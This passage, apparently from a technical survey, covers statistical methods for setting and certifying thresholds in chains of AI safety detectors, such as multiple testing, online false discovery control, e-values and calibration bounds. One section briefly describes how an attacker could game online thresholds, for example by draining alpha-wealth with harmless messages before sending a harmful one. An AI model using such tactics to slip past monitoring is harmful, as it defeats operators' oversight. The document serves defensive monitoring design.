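| Calibration requests scoring at least as high | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Simes limit | Simes limit for any dependence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| 8 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0024 |
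| 11 | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 | 0.0036 |
| 599 | 0.3000 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0048 |

Bonferroni and Holm pass the request because the smallest p-value, 0.0040, is above 0.0025. Šidák also passes it. The Simes test blocks it because the second-smallest p-value, 0.0045, is below 0.0050.

The Simes test keeps the false-block rate at or below α only under certain conditions. If the detectors err independently on harmless requests, the rate is exactly α. With two detectors, for example, the test blocks if either p-value is at most α/2 or if both are at most α. The first event has probability α − α²/4, and the second adds the remaining α²/4.

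The false-block rate is also at most α if the p-values satisfy a positive-dependence condition called PRDS. Roughly, this means that for a harmless request, a higher p-value from one detector never makes high p-values from the others less likely. Without any such condition, the rate can reach α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), which is 2.08α for four detectors.

Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values for different requests have the PRDS property when they are computed from the same calibration set. Magesh and colleagues point out that this proof does not cover several detectors that read the same request, because the detectors' p-values depend on each other through that request. They therefore divide the Simes limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, as in the last column of the table, and by a further factor that allows for limited calibration data.

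Even without the further factor, the corrected test passes the request in the table. It would still pass the request if the smallest p-value were 0.0020, whereas Bonferroni would block it. With four detectors and a 1% budget, for the corrected test to block a request that Bonferroni passes, at least three p-values must be at most 0.0036 or all four must be at most 0.0048. An operator who cannot assume positive dependence will therefore usually do better with Bonferroni.

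The uncorrected Simes test also gains little in the earlier example of a stronger and a weaker detector that err independently. With a 1% budget, it misses 23.3% of harmful requests, compared with 24.1% for equal Bonferroni or Šidák limits and 10.0% for the weighted sum of scores.

Magesh and colleagues, however, give a reason not to rely on sums. Suppose two scores both average 0 on ordinary inputs, but on unusual inputs one averages 1 and the other averages −1. The sum then has the same distribution for both kinds of input, so a threshold on it cannot do better than chance. Separate tests can still detect the rise in one score. If both scores average 1 on unusual inputs, the sum works better. The choice between a sum and separate tests depends on how well the operator knows what future harmful requests will look like.

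### Tests on images and hallucinations

Magesh and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, using 5,000 calibration images. In one experiment, they combined 11 scores from a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tried to detect images from four other collections. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in each collection. The energy score, a standard score based on the network's confidence, detected 73.2% to 81.2%.

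Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, used the same method to detect false answers from language models. They had each model answer each question 20 times and computed four scores that measure how much the answers disagree. They tested four models on two sets of questions. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combined test had the highest detection rate in three of the eight cases and was within 4.5 percentage points of the best score in the other five.

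The combined test helped mainly by avoiding very poor results. One score, based on how many words the answers shared, was the best of all in two cases, but in another it caught only 29.6% of the questions likely to produce hallucinations, while the combined test caught 86.5%.

These results do not test the theoretical guarantee, because Li and colleagues adjusted the limits to reach the 10% false-alarm rate instead of using the formula. They also say that their 1,000 calibration questions were too few for a strong guarantee.

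### False discoveries across many requests

Even when a chain has a low false-block rate, many of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its chain has a recall of 90% and a false-block rate of 0.1%. The chain blocks 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Precision is 900/1,899, or 47.4%, so 52.6% of the blocks are false discoveries.

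To reduce that share to 5% with the same recall, the chain could block only 47 harmless requests a day, or about one in 21,000. Recall would almost certainly fall at such a strict threshold. But at a base rate of 1%, the original chain would already have 90% precision.

Controlling the familywise error rate over a whole day's traffic would be far stricter. Keeping the chance of even one false block among 999,000 harmless requests to 5% would require a limit of about 0.000005% for each request. A conformal p-value could be that low only with at least about 20 million calibration requests.

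The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits this situation better because it limits the share of false alarms. Suppose an operator collects ten requests, each with one p-value, and sets a false discovery rate of 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit | Flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
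| 5 | 0.090 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 to 10 | 0.21 to 0.93 | 0.06 to 0.10 | no | no |

The largest rank within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags the top four requests, including the third. Bonferroni and Holm would flag only two, and a fixed limit of 10% would flag five.

Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) explain the procedure in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* through an estimate of the false discovery share. If an operator flags every request with a p-value up to s in a batch of m requests, at most about m × s of the flags should be false. Dividing m × s by the number of flags estimates the false share. At s = 0.038, the estimate is 0.38/4, or 9.5%, which is within the target. At s = 0.090, it is 0.90/5, or 18%. The procedure uses the largest s at which the estimate is no more than the target.

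The guarantee applies to the average over many batches, so any one batch may have a larger share of false alarms. It holds when the p-values are independent or have the PRDS property. Bates and colleagues proved that p-values computed from a shared calibration set have this property if the harmless requests are independent of each other and of the calibration data.

Sharing a calibration set can seriously inflate the error rate of other methods, such as Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values in a batch to decide whether anything in it is unusual. Bates and colleagues found that with three times as many new items as calibration items, the test's error rate was 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%. This happens because an unrepresentative calibration set shifts all the p-values in the same direction, and Fisher's test adds up the shifts.

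### Control over a stream of requests

A live service must decide on each request before the next arrives, so it cannot wait to sort a day's p-values. Online procedures set each test's threshold using only the results of earlier tests.

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, keeps a budget called alpha-wealth and risks part of it on each test. In the original rule, risking φ sets the test's p-value limit at φ/(1 + φ). If the test does not flag the request, the wealth falls by φ. If it does, the wealth rises by the target rate α. For example, with a target of 5%, a wealth of 0.04 and φ = 0.01, the limit is 0.0099, and the wealth becomes 0.03 without a flag or 0.09 with one. A flag adds wealth because the target allows more false alarms when there are more flags in total.

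LORD, a later procedure, follows the same idea as Benjamini-Hochberg. It keeps the sum of all limits so far, divided by the number of flags (or by 1 if there are none), at or below α. Robertson and colleagues give the formula for an improved version, LORD++:

αₜ = w₀γₜ + (α − w₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + α × (γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …).

Here αₜ is the limit for request t, w₀ is the starting wealth, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of earlier flags. The γ values are decreasing weights that add up to 1. They spread the starting wealth, and the amount added after each flag, over the requests that follow. In the table, α is 10%, w₀ is 5%, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In practice, the weights would decrease more slowly.

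| Request | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.0250 | no |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.0125 | no |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | yes |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.0281 | no |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.0141 | yes |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.0570 | no |

After six requests, the limits add up to 0.143. Dividing by two flags gives 7.1%, which is below the target.

SAFFRON (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) avoids deducting wealth for requests that are probably harmful. By default, it deducts wealth only when a p-value is above 0.5, and then it deducts twice the usual amount. Harmless requests have p-values above 0.5 about half the time, so the average deduction for them is correct. Harmful requests rarely have p-values that high, so they leave more wealth for later tests.

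These procedures can work well when real discoveries are common. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 tests from a mouse genetics database. LORD++ made 8,517 discoveries and SAFFRON made 14,268, compared with 795 for a Bonferroni-type method that never replenishes its error budget. Benjamini-Hochberg, which used all the results at once, made 12,907.

### Problems with online control for AI safety

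Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and LORD catches all of them at a target of 5%, the limits for those 1,000 requests can total only a little more than 5%, an average of about 0.005% each. The limits fall further during a long period without flags. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) describes the resulting problem, alpha-death, in which a procedure has too little wealth left to detect anything.

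SAFFRON helps little here because, as Robertson and colleagues note, its advantage depends on a substantial share of real signals, such as 10% or 20%. It could be more useful on a queue that other detectors have already filtered. In the running example, 43% of the requests flagged by at least two of three detectors are harmful. The operator would then have to calibrate the p-values on harmless requests that also reached the queue.

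Late results also make error control harder, because a slow reasoning model or a human reviewer may still be reviewing one request when hundreds more arrive. In *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2018) simulated a version of LORD that ignored unfinished tests. With a target of 5%, it controlled the false discovery rate only if at least 40% of the hypotheses tested were real discoveries. Their corrected procedures make worst-case assumptions about unfinished tests, which restores control but makes the limits stricter. With enough unfinished tests, they behave like a Bonferroni-type method.

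LORD and SAFFRON do not require feedback on whether earlier flags were correct, but reviewers often find this out. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) extends alpha-investing to adjust its limits using the true answers, even when these arrive late or are only partly available.

The original proofs for LORD and SAFFRON require independent p-values, though a weaker condition is enough to control only the ratio of expected false flags to expected flags. Requests in one conversation, or copies of one jailbreak sent from many accounts, are not independent. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the guarantee to p-values that are positively related to their neighbours. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues review, LORD++ kept the false discovery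 rate within its target when test results were correlated, but SAFFRON exceeded the target in some cases with few real discoveries.

Adversaries could exploit the way the limits respond to earlier requests. An attacker could send a long series of harmless messages to use up the wealth, then send a harmful one when the limit is very low. Sending many obviously harmful messages would instead earn wealth and loosen the limits, so that the service blocks more requests from innocent users. Robertson and colleagues describe the second effect as "piggybacking", though without an attacker in mind, and report a variant that gives old flags less and less weight to limit both problems. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) show in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* that batches are vulnerable too, since changing one test score can sometimes greatly increase the false discovery rate.

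### False alarms over a conversation

Even with fixed thresholds, false blocks accumulate for someone who sends many messages. If each harmless message has a 0.1% chance of being blocked and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 50 messages is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%.

| Harmless messages | Chance of at least one false block |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
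| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

To keep the chance of any false block to 1% over a 50-message conversation, each message could have a false-block rate of only 0.02%. If each message goes through four detectors, the conversation involves 200 tests, and the Bonferroni limit on each test's false-positive rate is 0.005%.

Messages in a conversation usually concern the same subject, so their errors are likely to be related. For 50 messages with a 0.1% false-block rate, the chance of at least one false block could be from 0.1% to 5%, depending on how the errors are related, but the average number of false blocks per conversation is always 0.05. If the errors are independent, about 49 conversations in 1,000 contain a false block. If they overlap completely, one conversation in 1,000 has all 50 of its messages blocked, which could happen to a nurse who asks many questions about overdoses.

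An operator can allow for this dependence by calibrating on complete conversations. The operator records the highest message score in each harmless conversation in the calibration set, then sets the threshold at a high percentile of these maximum scores. This method requires no assumption about how the scores within a conversation are related. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use it in *E-valuator* to detect when an AI agent will fail at a task.

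In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) also define the false-alarm rate over a whole conversation or answer, and choose a single threshold to control it. They tested the method with Llama Guard scores on conversations in which people had tried to make a model produce harmful output. The false-alarm rate stayed within its target, but the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. On another dataset, with a detector trained for that data, it caught nearly all harmful outputs. Calibrating the threshold controls false alarms even with a poor detector, but it doesn't help that detector catch more harmful outputs.

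A single threshold for complete conversations also produces more false alarms in long conversations than in short ones. Suppose half of all conversations have 10 messages, half have 190, and the overall false-alarm rate is 1%. If errors are independent, the rate would be about 0.1% for short conversations and 1.9% for long ones. An operator who wants equal rates needs a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

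### Repeated checks on the same account

An operator may want to test all the messages from an account together and repeat the test as each new message arrives. Ordinary p-values are unsuitable for this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which checking a p-value 100 times as data arrived, and stopping when it fell below 5%, produced false positives in 37.6% of studies.

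E-values allow repeated checks. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is one such measure. In the running example, it is 40 when the classifier flags a message and 0.204 when it doesn't. A harmless message has a 2% chance of a flag, so the average for harmless messages is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.204, which is 1.

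The operator multiplies these ratios as messages arrive. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a harmless account's product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the operator checks. To keep this probability at or below 1%, the operator would act when the product reaches 100. A flag on an account's first message brings the product to only 40, but flags on the first two bring it to 1,600.

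This simple product is good at detecting accounts that send harmful messages from the start but poor at detecting those that begin later. Twenty unflagged messages reduce the product to about 0.00000000000002, and only ten flags in a row would bring it back above 100. The operator can instead start a new product at each of the first 50 messages and average them all, counting those that have not started as 1. Three flags in a row after 20 unflagged messages would then be enough. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is still an e-value, even if the e-values are dependent. An operator could therefore average the e-values from several detectors without a Bonferroni correction.

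Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one averages at most 1 given the account's earlier messages. A harmless account that keeps discussing poisons may break this condition because one false flag makes another more likely. To handle related scores, Sadhuka and colleagues learn a likelihood ratio for the whole sequence so far and set the threshold from the highest values in calibration runs. Schirmer and colleagues compared this sequential method with their single threshold on the original scores. A version of the sequential method caught more harmful cases on the conversations scored by Llama Guard, but the single threshold caught more on the other dataset and raised alarms earlier on both.

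### Which rate to use for blocking, review and bans

For automatic blocking, the false-block rate per request is the most suitable measure. It measures how often the service interrupts harmless users, and with fixed thresholds it does not depend on what other people send. Under a false discovery target, it would depend on the amount of abuse. In the earlier example, a 5% target allowed one false block per 21,000 harmless requests. If the harmful share of traffic rose from 0.1% to 10% during an attack, the same target would allow one per 190. An attack may justify thresholds that allow more false blocks, but how many more depends on the harm done by misses and by false blocks, which a false discovery target does not account for.

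Online control would also treat identical requests differently. In the LORD++ example, the service flagged the fifth request, which had a p-value of 0.010, but would have passed it as the third. The service could not sensibly explain this to a blocked user.

The false discovery rate is better suited to human review because it measures the expected share of reviews spent on harmless cases. Bates and colleagues give the similar example of bank staff checking transactions flagged as possible fraud. At a precision of 47%, more than half of the cases reviewers open are harmless. Reviewers can usually wait for a batch, so the operator can use Benjamini-Hochberg and avoid the difficulties of online control.

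Audits of models have the same advantage. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses false discovery control to check apparent changes in a model's behaviour, and recommends its method for audits after the fact, not for real-time monitoring.

Account bans call for controlling the familywise error rate over everything an account has sent, since a single wrong ban can make someone lose access to their work. Banning an account after one flag would be indefensible for heavy users, because at a 0.1% false-block rate per message, it would ban 63% of harmless accounts that had sent 1,000 messages. Requiring five flags would reduce this to 0.36% if errors were independent, which is still about 3,600 out of a million such accounts. But errors are not independent. They cluster in the messages of people whose work involves sensitive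 subjects, so most of the wrong bans would fall on them.

The operator can instead compare each account's flag count with the counts of harmless accounts that have sent a similar number of messages. Limiting wrong bans to one in 100,000 accounts requires at least 99,999 harmless accounts for calibration. They must include enough nurses, security researchers and others whose ordinary messages resemble abuse. Few operators could verify that many accounts, so a person should review the evidence before a ban.

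## Theory: certifying thresholds with limited calibration data

The calculations so far took each detector's error rates as known, but an operator has to estimate them from a calibration set. A small set can make a chain look better than it is. Suppose a chain blocks none of 1,000 harmless test requests. A chain with a false-block rate of 0.1% would get this result 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.3% would get it 5% of the time.

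### Why tuned thresholds break the budget

A common way to set a threshold is to lower it until the false-block rate on a sample just meets the budget. The sample rate is about as likely to be too low as too high, so the true rate exceeds the budget about half the time. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this with 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 items each. In each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

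In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found a larger overshoot in email filters. They tuned thresholds on a validation set to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. The filter flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails when Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the scores, 1.5% with GPT-4o, and 0.8% with BERT, a small language model trained for the task. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone would not turn 1% into 4%. Tied scores may partly explain the overshoot. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so moving the threshold past one of them changes whether a large group of emails is flagged.

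Bista and colleagues then set the thresholds with conformal p-values from 2,000 other legitimate emails. With Claude, this reduced the false-block rate to 0.8% and recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, it reduced the false-block rate to 0.1% and recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three randomised GPT-4o scores for each email gave a finer scale, and recall was then 73.2% at a false-block rate of 0.5%.

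### The order-statistic rule

Tong and colleagues calculate how much safety margin a threshold needs. The operator sorts the scores of n harmless calibration requests from lowest to highest and sets the threshold just above the k-th score. If α is the false-block budget, the probability that the true false-block rate exceeds α is at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

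where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The operator uses the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ, the accepted risk of breaking the budget. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%.

To derive the formula, let q be the score that a share α of harmless requests exceed. The threshold is the k-th calibration score, and it breaks the budget only if it is below q. This happens only if at least k of the n scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, so v(k) is the binomial probability of k or more successes in n trials. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector.

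The safest choice is k = n, which puts the threshold above every calibration score. In that case v(n) = (1 − α)^n, so the rule can give a guarantee only if

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a budget of 0.1% at 95% confidence, this is log 0.05 / log 0.999, or 2,994.2. The operator therefore needs at least 2,995 harmless requests, and the chain must block none of them. For a budget of 5%, 59 requests would be enough.

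More data allows a lower threshold. The table applies the rule to the stronger detector from the earlier example, whose harmful scores average 3 standard deviations above its harmless ones. The last two columns are medians over many possible calibration sets.

| Harmless calibration requests | Flags allowed among them | True false-block rate | Miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.023% | 69% |
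| about 4,740 | 1 | 0.035% | 65% |
| about 16,960 | 10 | 0.063% | 59% |
| about 118,000 | 100 | 0.085% | 55% |
| unlimited | – | 0.100% | 54% |

With the minimum amount of data, the detector typically uses less than a quarter of its budget and has a miss rate on harmful requests 15 percentage points higher than it would with unlimited data.

The same arithmetic works for testing a chain whose thresholds are already fixed. A chain whose actual false-block rate is 0.05%, half the budget, would pass a test that allows no blocks in 2,995 harmless requests only 22% of the time. It would pass about 76% of the time if the test used 16,960 requests and allowed up to 10 blocks.

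Other statistical bounds can require far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses one that adds √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)] to the false positive rate observed on n safe items. An operator would need more than 1.8 million safe items to reduce this margin to 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. The bound holds for all score thresholds at once, which the order-statistic rule does not guarantee, but its margin does not shrink when the false positive budget is smaller.

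### The cost of trying many combinations

An operator will want to compare many combinations of a chain's thresholds. Suppose the operator tries 100 combinations on the same 2,995 harmless requests and accepts any that blocks none of them. A combination with a true false-block rate just above 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If all 100 combinations had that rate and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 99.4%. Real combinations share detectors, so the chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

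A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by 100, so each combination must pass at a risk of 0.05%. The minimum number of harmless requests becomes log 0.0005 / log 0.999, or about 7,600. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so a million combinations would require about 16,800 requests.

The operator can avoid the correction by choosing a combination on one set of data and testing only that combination on fresh data. The minimum is then 2,995 again. But if the combination fails, the operator has certified nothing, and testing another on the same fresh data requires the correction again.

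### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method for searching safely. For a chain, it has three steps:

1. List the threshold combinations to consider. For each one, state the hypothesis that its false-block rate is above the budget.
2. Run the harmless calibration requests through the chain at each combination and calculate a p-value. This is the probability that a chain with a false-block rate of exactly α would block as few requests as this one did, or fewer.
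3. Reject hypotheses with a method that controls the familywise error rate at δ, and keep the combinations whose hypotheses it rejects.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every combination kept is within the budget. The operator can therefore choose the one with the highest estimated recall, even if the recall estimates come from the same calibration data.

Fixed-sequence testing is often better than Bonferroni for the last step. The operator puts the combinations in order before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each at the full 5%. The operator stops at the first failure and keeps the combinations that passed. No correction is necessary, because a bad combination can get through only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

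With 10,000 harmless requests and a 0.1% false-block budget, a Bonferroni correction over 100 threshold combinations accepts a combination only if it blocks at most 1 request. Fixed-sequence testing accepts combinations that block up to 4. This advantage depends on testing the combinations in a good order, since one unlucky failure early on ends the search.

The possible values of a single threshold can be ordered by strictness, but combinations of two or more thresholds have no natural order, because one combination may be stricter at the first stage and another at the second. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also use graphical testing, in which each combination starts with a share of the 5%. If a combination passes its test, its share is redistributed to neighbouring combinations.

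One test of this method used a system with two thresholds. A detector rejected images unlike the training data, and a classifier then gave a set of possible labels for the rest. The limits were 5% for wrongly rejected images and 1% for label sets that left out the right answer. With 8,000 calibration images and about a million threshold pairs to choose from, the chosen pair broke a limit in 10% of trials, exactly the rate allowed. The detector still caught more than 99% of the unusual images from another collection.

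This experiment also shows how to certify two error rates together. Each combination gets a p-value for each limit, and the test uses the larger one. With enough harmful examples, an operator could use this method to set limits on both false blocks and misses. Certifying a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 harmful requests with none missed, and certifying a rate of at most 1% requires at least 299.

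### Pareto Testing

Most threshold combinations are not worth testing, because another combination has both fewer false blocks and fewer misses. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) removes these first. It uses half of the calibration data to find the Pareto front, the combinations that no other combination beats on every measure. For a chain, this is the upper edge of the cloud of operating points described earlier. The method then orders the combinations on the front from most to least likely to meet the limits, and applies fixed-sequence testing to them in that order with the other half of the data.

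Pareto Testing was tested on language models that save computation by skipping parts of their work, with three thresholds to set and 6,480 possible combinations. The risk of exceeding a limit on lost accuracy could be at most 10%. Choosing the combination that used the least computation while meeting the limit on the sample led to exceeding it more than 10% of the time. Pareto Testing stayed within the allowed risk, and on all five text-classification tasks its choices used the least computation of the methods that did so.

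Splitting the data requires many harmless requests when the budget is small. For a 0.1% budget, the testing half must contain at least 2,995 harmless requests, so an equal split needs at least 5,990 in total. That is still fewer than the roughly 11,770 that Bonferroni would need for 6,480 combinations.

### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise with less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest threshold at which

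(number of calibration requests blocked + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For false blocks, where each request counts as 0 or 1, this method is the same as blocking every request whose conformal p-value is at most α. It also covers errors of varying size. A false-block budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless calibration requests, about a third of what the order-statistic rule requires.

As with those p-values, the guarantee covers only the average over possible calibration sets, whereas the order-statistic rule limits the chance that the operator's own threshold exceeds the budget. With 999 calibration requests, the threshold has to be above all their scores, and its true false-block rate has a 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%, chance of being above 0.1%. The average stays within 0.1% because other calibration sets give lower rates.

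The paper's experiments show the same spread. In one, the aim was to miss at most 10% of the pixels in images of intestinal polyps, using 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, as promised, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were above 10%. A guarantee on the average may be good enough for a company that recalibrates hundreds of filters a year, but an operator who sets one chain's thresholds and promises customers a limit needs the stronger guarantee.

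Conformal risk control also requires that the error never increase as the threshold rises. The false-block rate meets this condition under both block-on-any and block-on-all, but the share of blocks that are false does not, because it can rise with the threshold if some of the highest-scoring requests are harmless. Without the condition, the average error can be almost as large as the maximum possible error. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some errors that violate the condition, if the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one calibration item hardly changes the result. Learn then Test does not need the condition.

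### A certified cascade of language-model judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) certified a complete cascade of language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small model, goes first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 isn't confident enough either, to GPT-4. If none of the three is confident enough, the cascade gives no verdict.

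The user sets a target, such as 85% agreement with human judgments, and accepts some risk of missing it, such as 10%. To calibrate the first judge, the procedure starts at a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on comparisons where its confidence is above the threshold. It uses this count to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step, as in fixed-sequence testing, and stops before the limit exceeds 15%.

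Each later judge's threshold is set the same way, using only the calibration comparisons that the earlier judges left undecided. Each of the three judges is allowed a third of the 10% risk, so the chance that any of them exceeds the disagreement limit is at most 10%. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of its judges' rates, so if all three are within the limit, the cascade is too.

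Jung and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, using 500 calibration examples for the two datasets in the table. Coverage is the share of comparisons that received a verdict.

| Dataset and target | Method | Splits that met the target | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries, 90% | Certified cascade | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, threshold tuned without a margin | 47.5% | 57.7% |
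| Chatbot answers, 85% | Certified cascade | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4, threshold tuned without a margin | 54.4% | 60.9% |

The tuned thresholds failed about half the time, as in the simulation by Tong and colleagues. The certified cascade met its target as often as guaranteed. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts on the chatbot answers.

A safety chain could not use this guarantee unchanged. The guarantee covers accuracy, which combines false blocks and misses, so an operator would have to calibrate on harmless and harmful requests separately. The cascade also left more than a third of the comparisons undecided, whereas a chain must block each request, pass it, or send it to a human reviewer.

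### Calibrating the chain as a whole

Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge on the cases that earlier judges leave undecided, because a later stage never receives ordinary traffic. In an earlier example, a second stage wrongly flagged 2% of all harmless requests but 10% of the harmless requests that the first stage had flagged. Certifying the 2% rate would be useless in that chain, however many requests the operator had tested.

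Calibrating each stage on the requests that reach it solves this problem but uses a lot of data. For example, a block-on-all chain with a 0.1% budget could let the first stage flag 2% of harmless requests and the second stage flag 5% of those. If the two certificates split the 5% risk evenly, the second stage must clear at least 72 harmless requests that the first has flagged. Collecting those 72 takes about 3,600 harmless requests. A block-on-any chain of four stages, each with a quarter of the budget and of the risk, would need about 17,500.

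Testing the complete chain takes only 2,995 harmless requests in both cases. The operator sends each one through all the stages, as in live use, and records whether the chain blocks it. This yes-or-no result already includes the effect of any overlap between the stages' errors.

The operator can also use the order-statistic rule to set the thresholds of a whole chain by first combining the stages' scores into one. Under block-on-any, the operator can use separate data to convert each stage's score to a common scale, then give each request the highest of its converted scores. Changing the threshold on this combined score moves all the stages' thresholds together. Under block-on-all, the operator uses the lowest converted score instead. The conversion can favour the stronger detector, as in the Lagrange calculation, but it has to be final before calibration begins.

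The calibration requests must come from the traffic that enters the chain, because logs from the last stage leave out everything that earlier stages stopped. If a stage checks answers, the main model must answer each calibration request, so a new version of that model can invalidate the certificate even if no detector has changed. Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating on a fresh set of legitimate items after every update to the scoring model.

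### When future requests differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the calibration requests. Tong and colleagues' order-statistic rule requires the items to be independent draws from one distribution. Conformal methods require only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and future items is equally likely. The guarantee still holds when scores are badly calibrated, as *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) points out, but a change in the traffic undermines it.

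A small change in harmless traffic can exceed a small budget. Bista and colleagues give the bound α + ε for conformal p-values, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new harmless traffic. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are of a new kind, such as questions from a hospital that has just become a customer, and the chain blocks all of them. A certified rate of 0.1% then becomes 1.1%.

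The calibration set may also be unrepresentative from the start. If the operator collects harmless requests only from those the current chain passed, the set contains none of the requests that the chain blocks by mistake. Many messages from a few users also provide less information than the same number from different users. If the set has only the minimum of 2,995 requests, a single high-scoring harmful request mislabelled as harmless forces the threshold above its score.

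For misses, the assumption is harder to defend, because attackers change their requests when a chain blocks them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) show that a small sample of harmful requests proves little even without an attacker. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and set each one's strictest threshold so that it caught all of 100 harmful test prompts. By the order-statistic rule, catching all 100 certifies at 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%. In a set of 10,000 harmful prompts, some scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. At these thresholds, the BERT classifier also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts, and the GPT-2 classifier flagged 83.

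Kezins and colleagues looked for a guarantee that does not depend on sampling. They recorded the internal numbers that each classifier computes for known harmful prompts just before its final step, drew a box around them, and calculated the lowest score that any point in the box could get. If that score were above the threshold, the classifier would be certain to flag everything in the box. Every box failed this test, and a box around all the known prompts had to fail because the classifiers missed some of those prompts.

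They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same numbers and calculated how much of the modelled harmful region was above a threshold that balanced the two errors. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages don't measure recall on live traffic. The Llama classifier separated harmful from harmless test prompts much better than the GPT-2 one, yet its percentage was lower, perhaps because they had to model its much larger set of internal numbers with a simpler distribution. The method covers only the last step of the classifier and only the kinds of harm in the sample.

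Researchers can measure how much a shift increases harmful answers by leaving whole categories out of the calibration data. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, did this for safety routing, in which a system chooses which of several language models should answer a request. They compared the model that did least harm on the calibration requests with the one that did least harm on the test requests. When they split the requests at random, the first model's rate of harmful answers on the test requests was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher. When the test requests came from categories of harm absent from the calibration data, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points. On AgentDojo, a set of attacks on AI agents, the difference grew seven- to ninefold when they held out whole groups of tasks.

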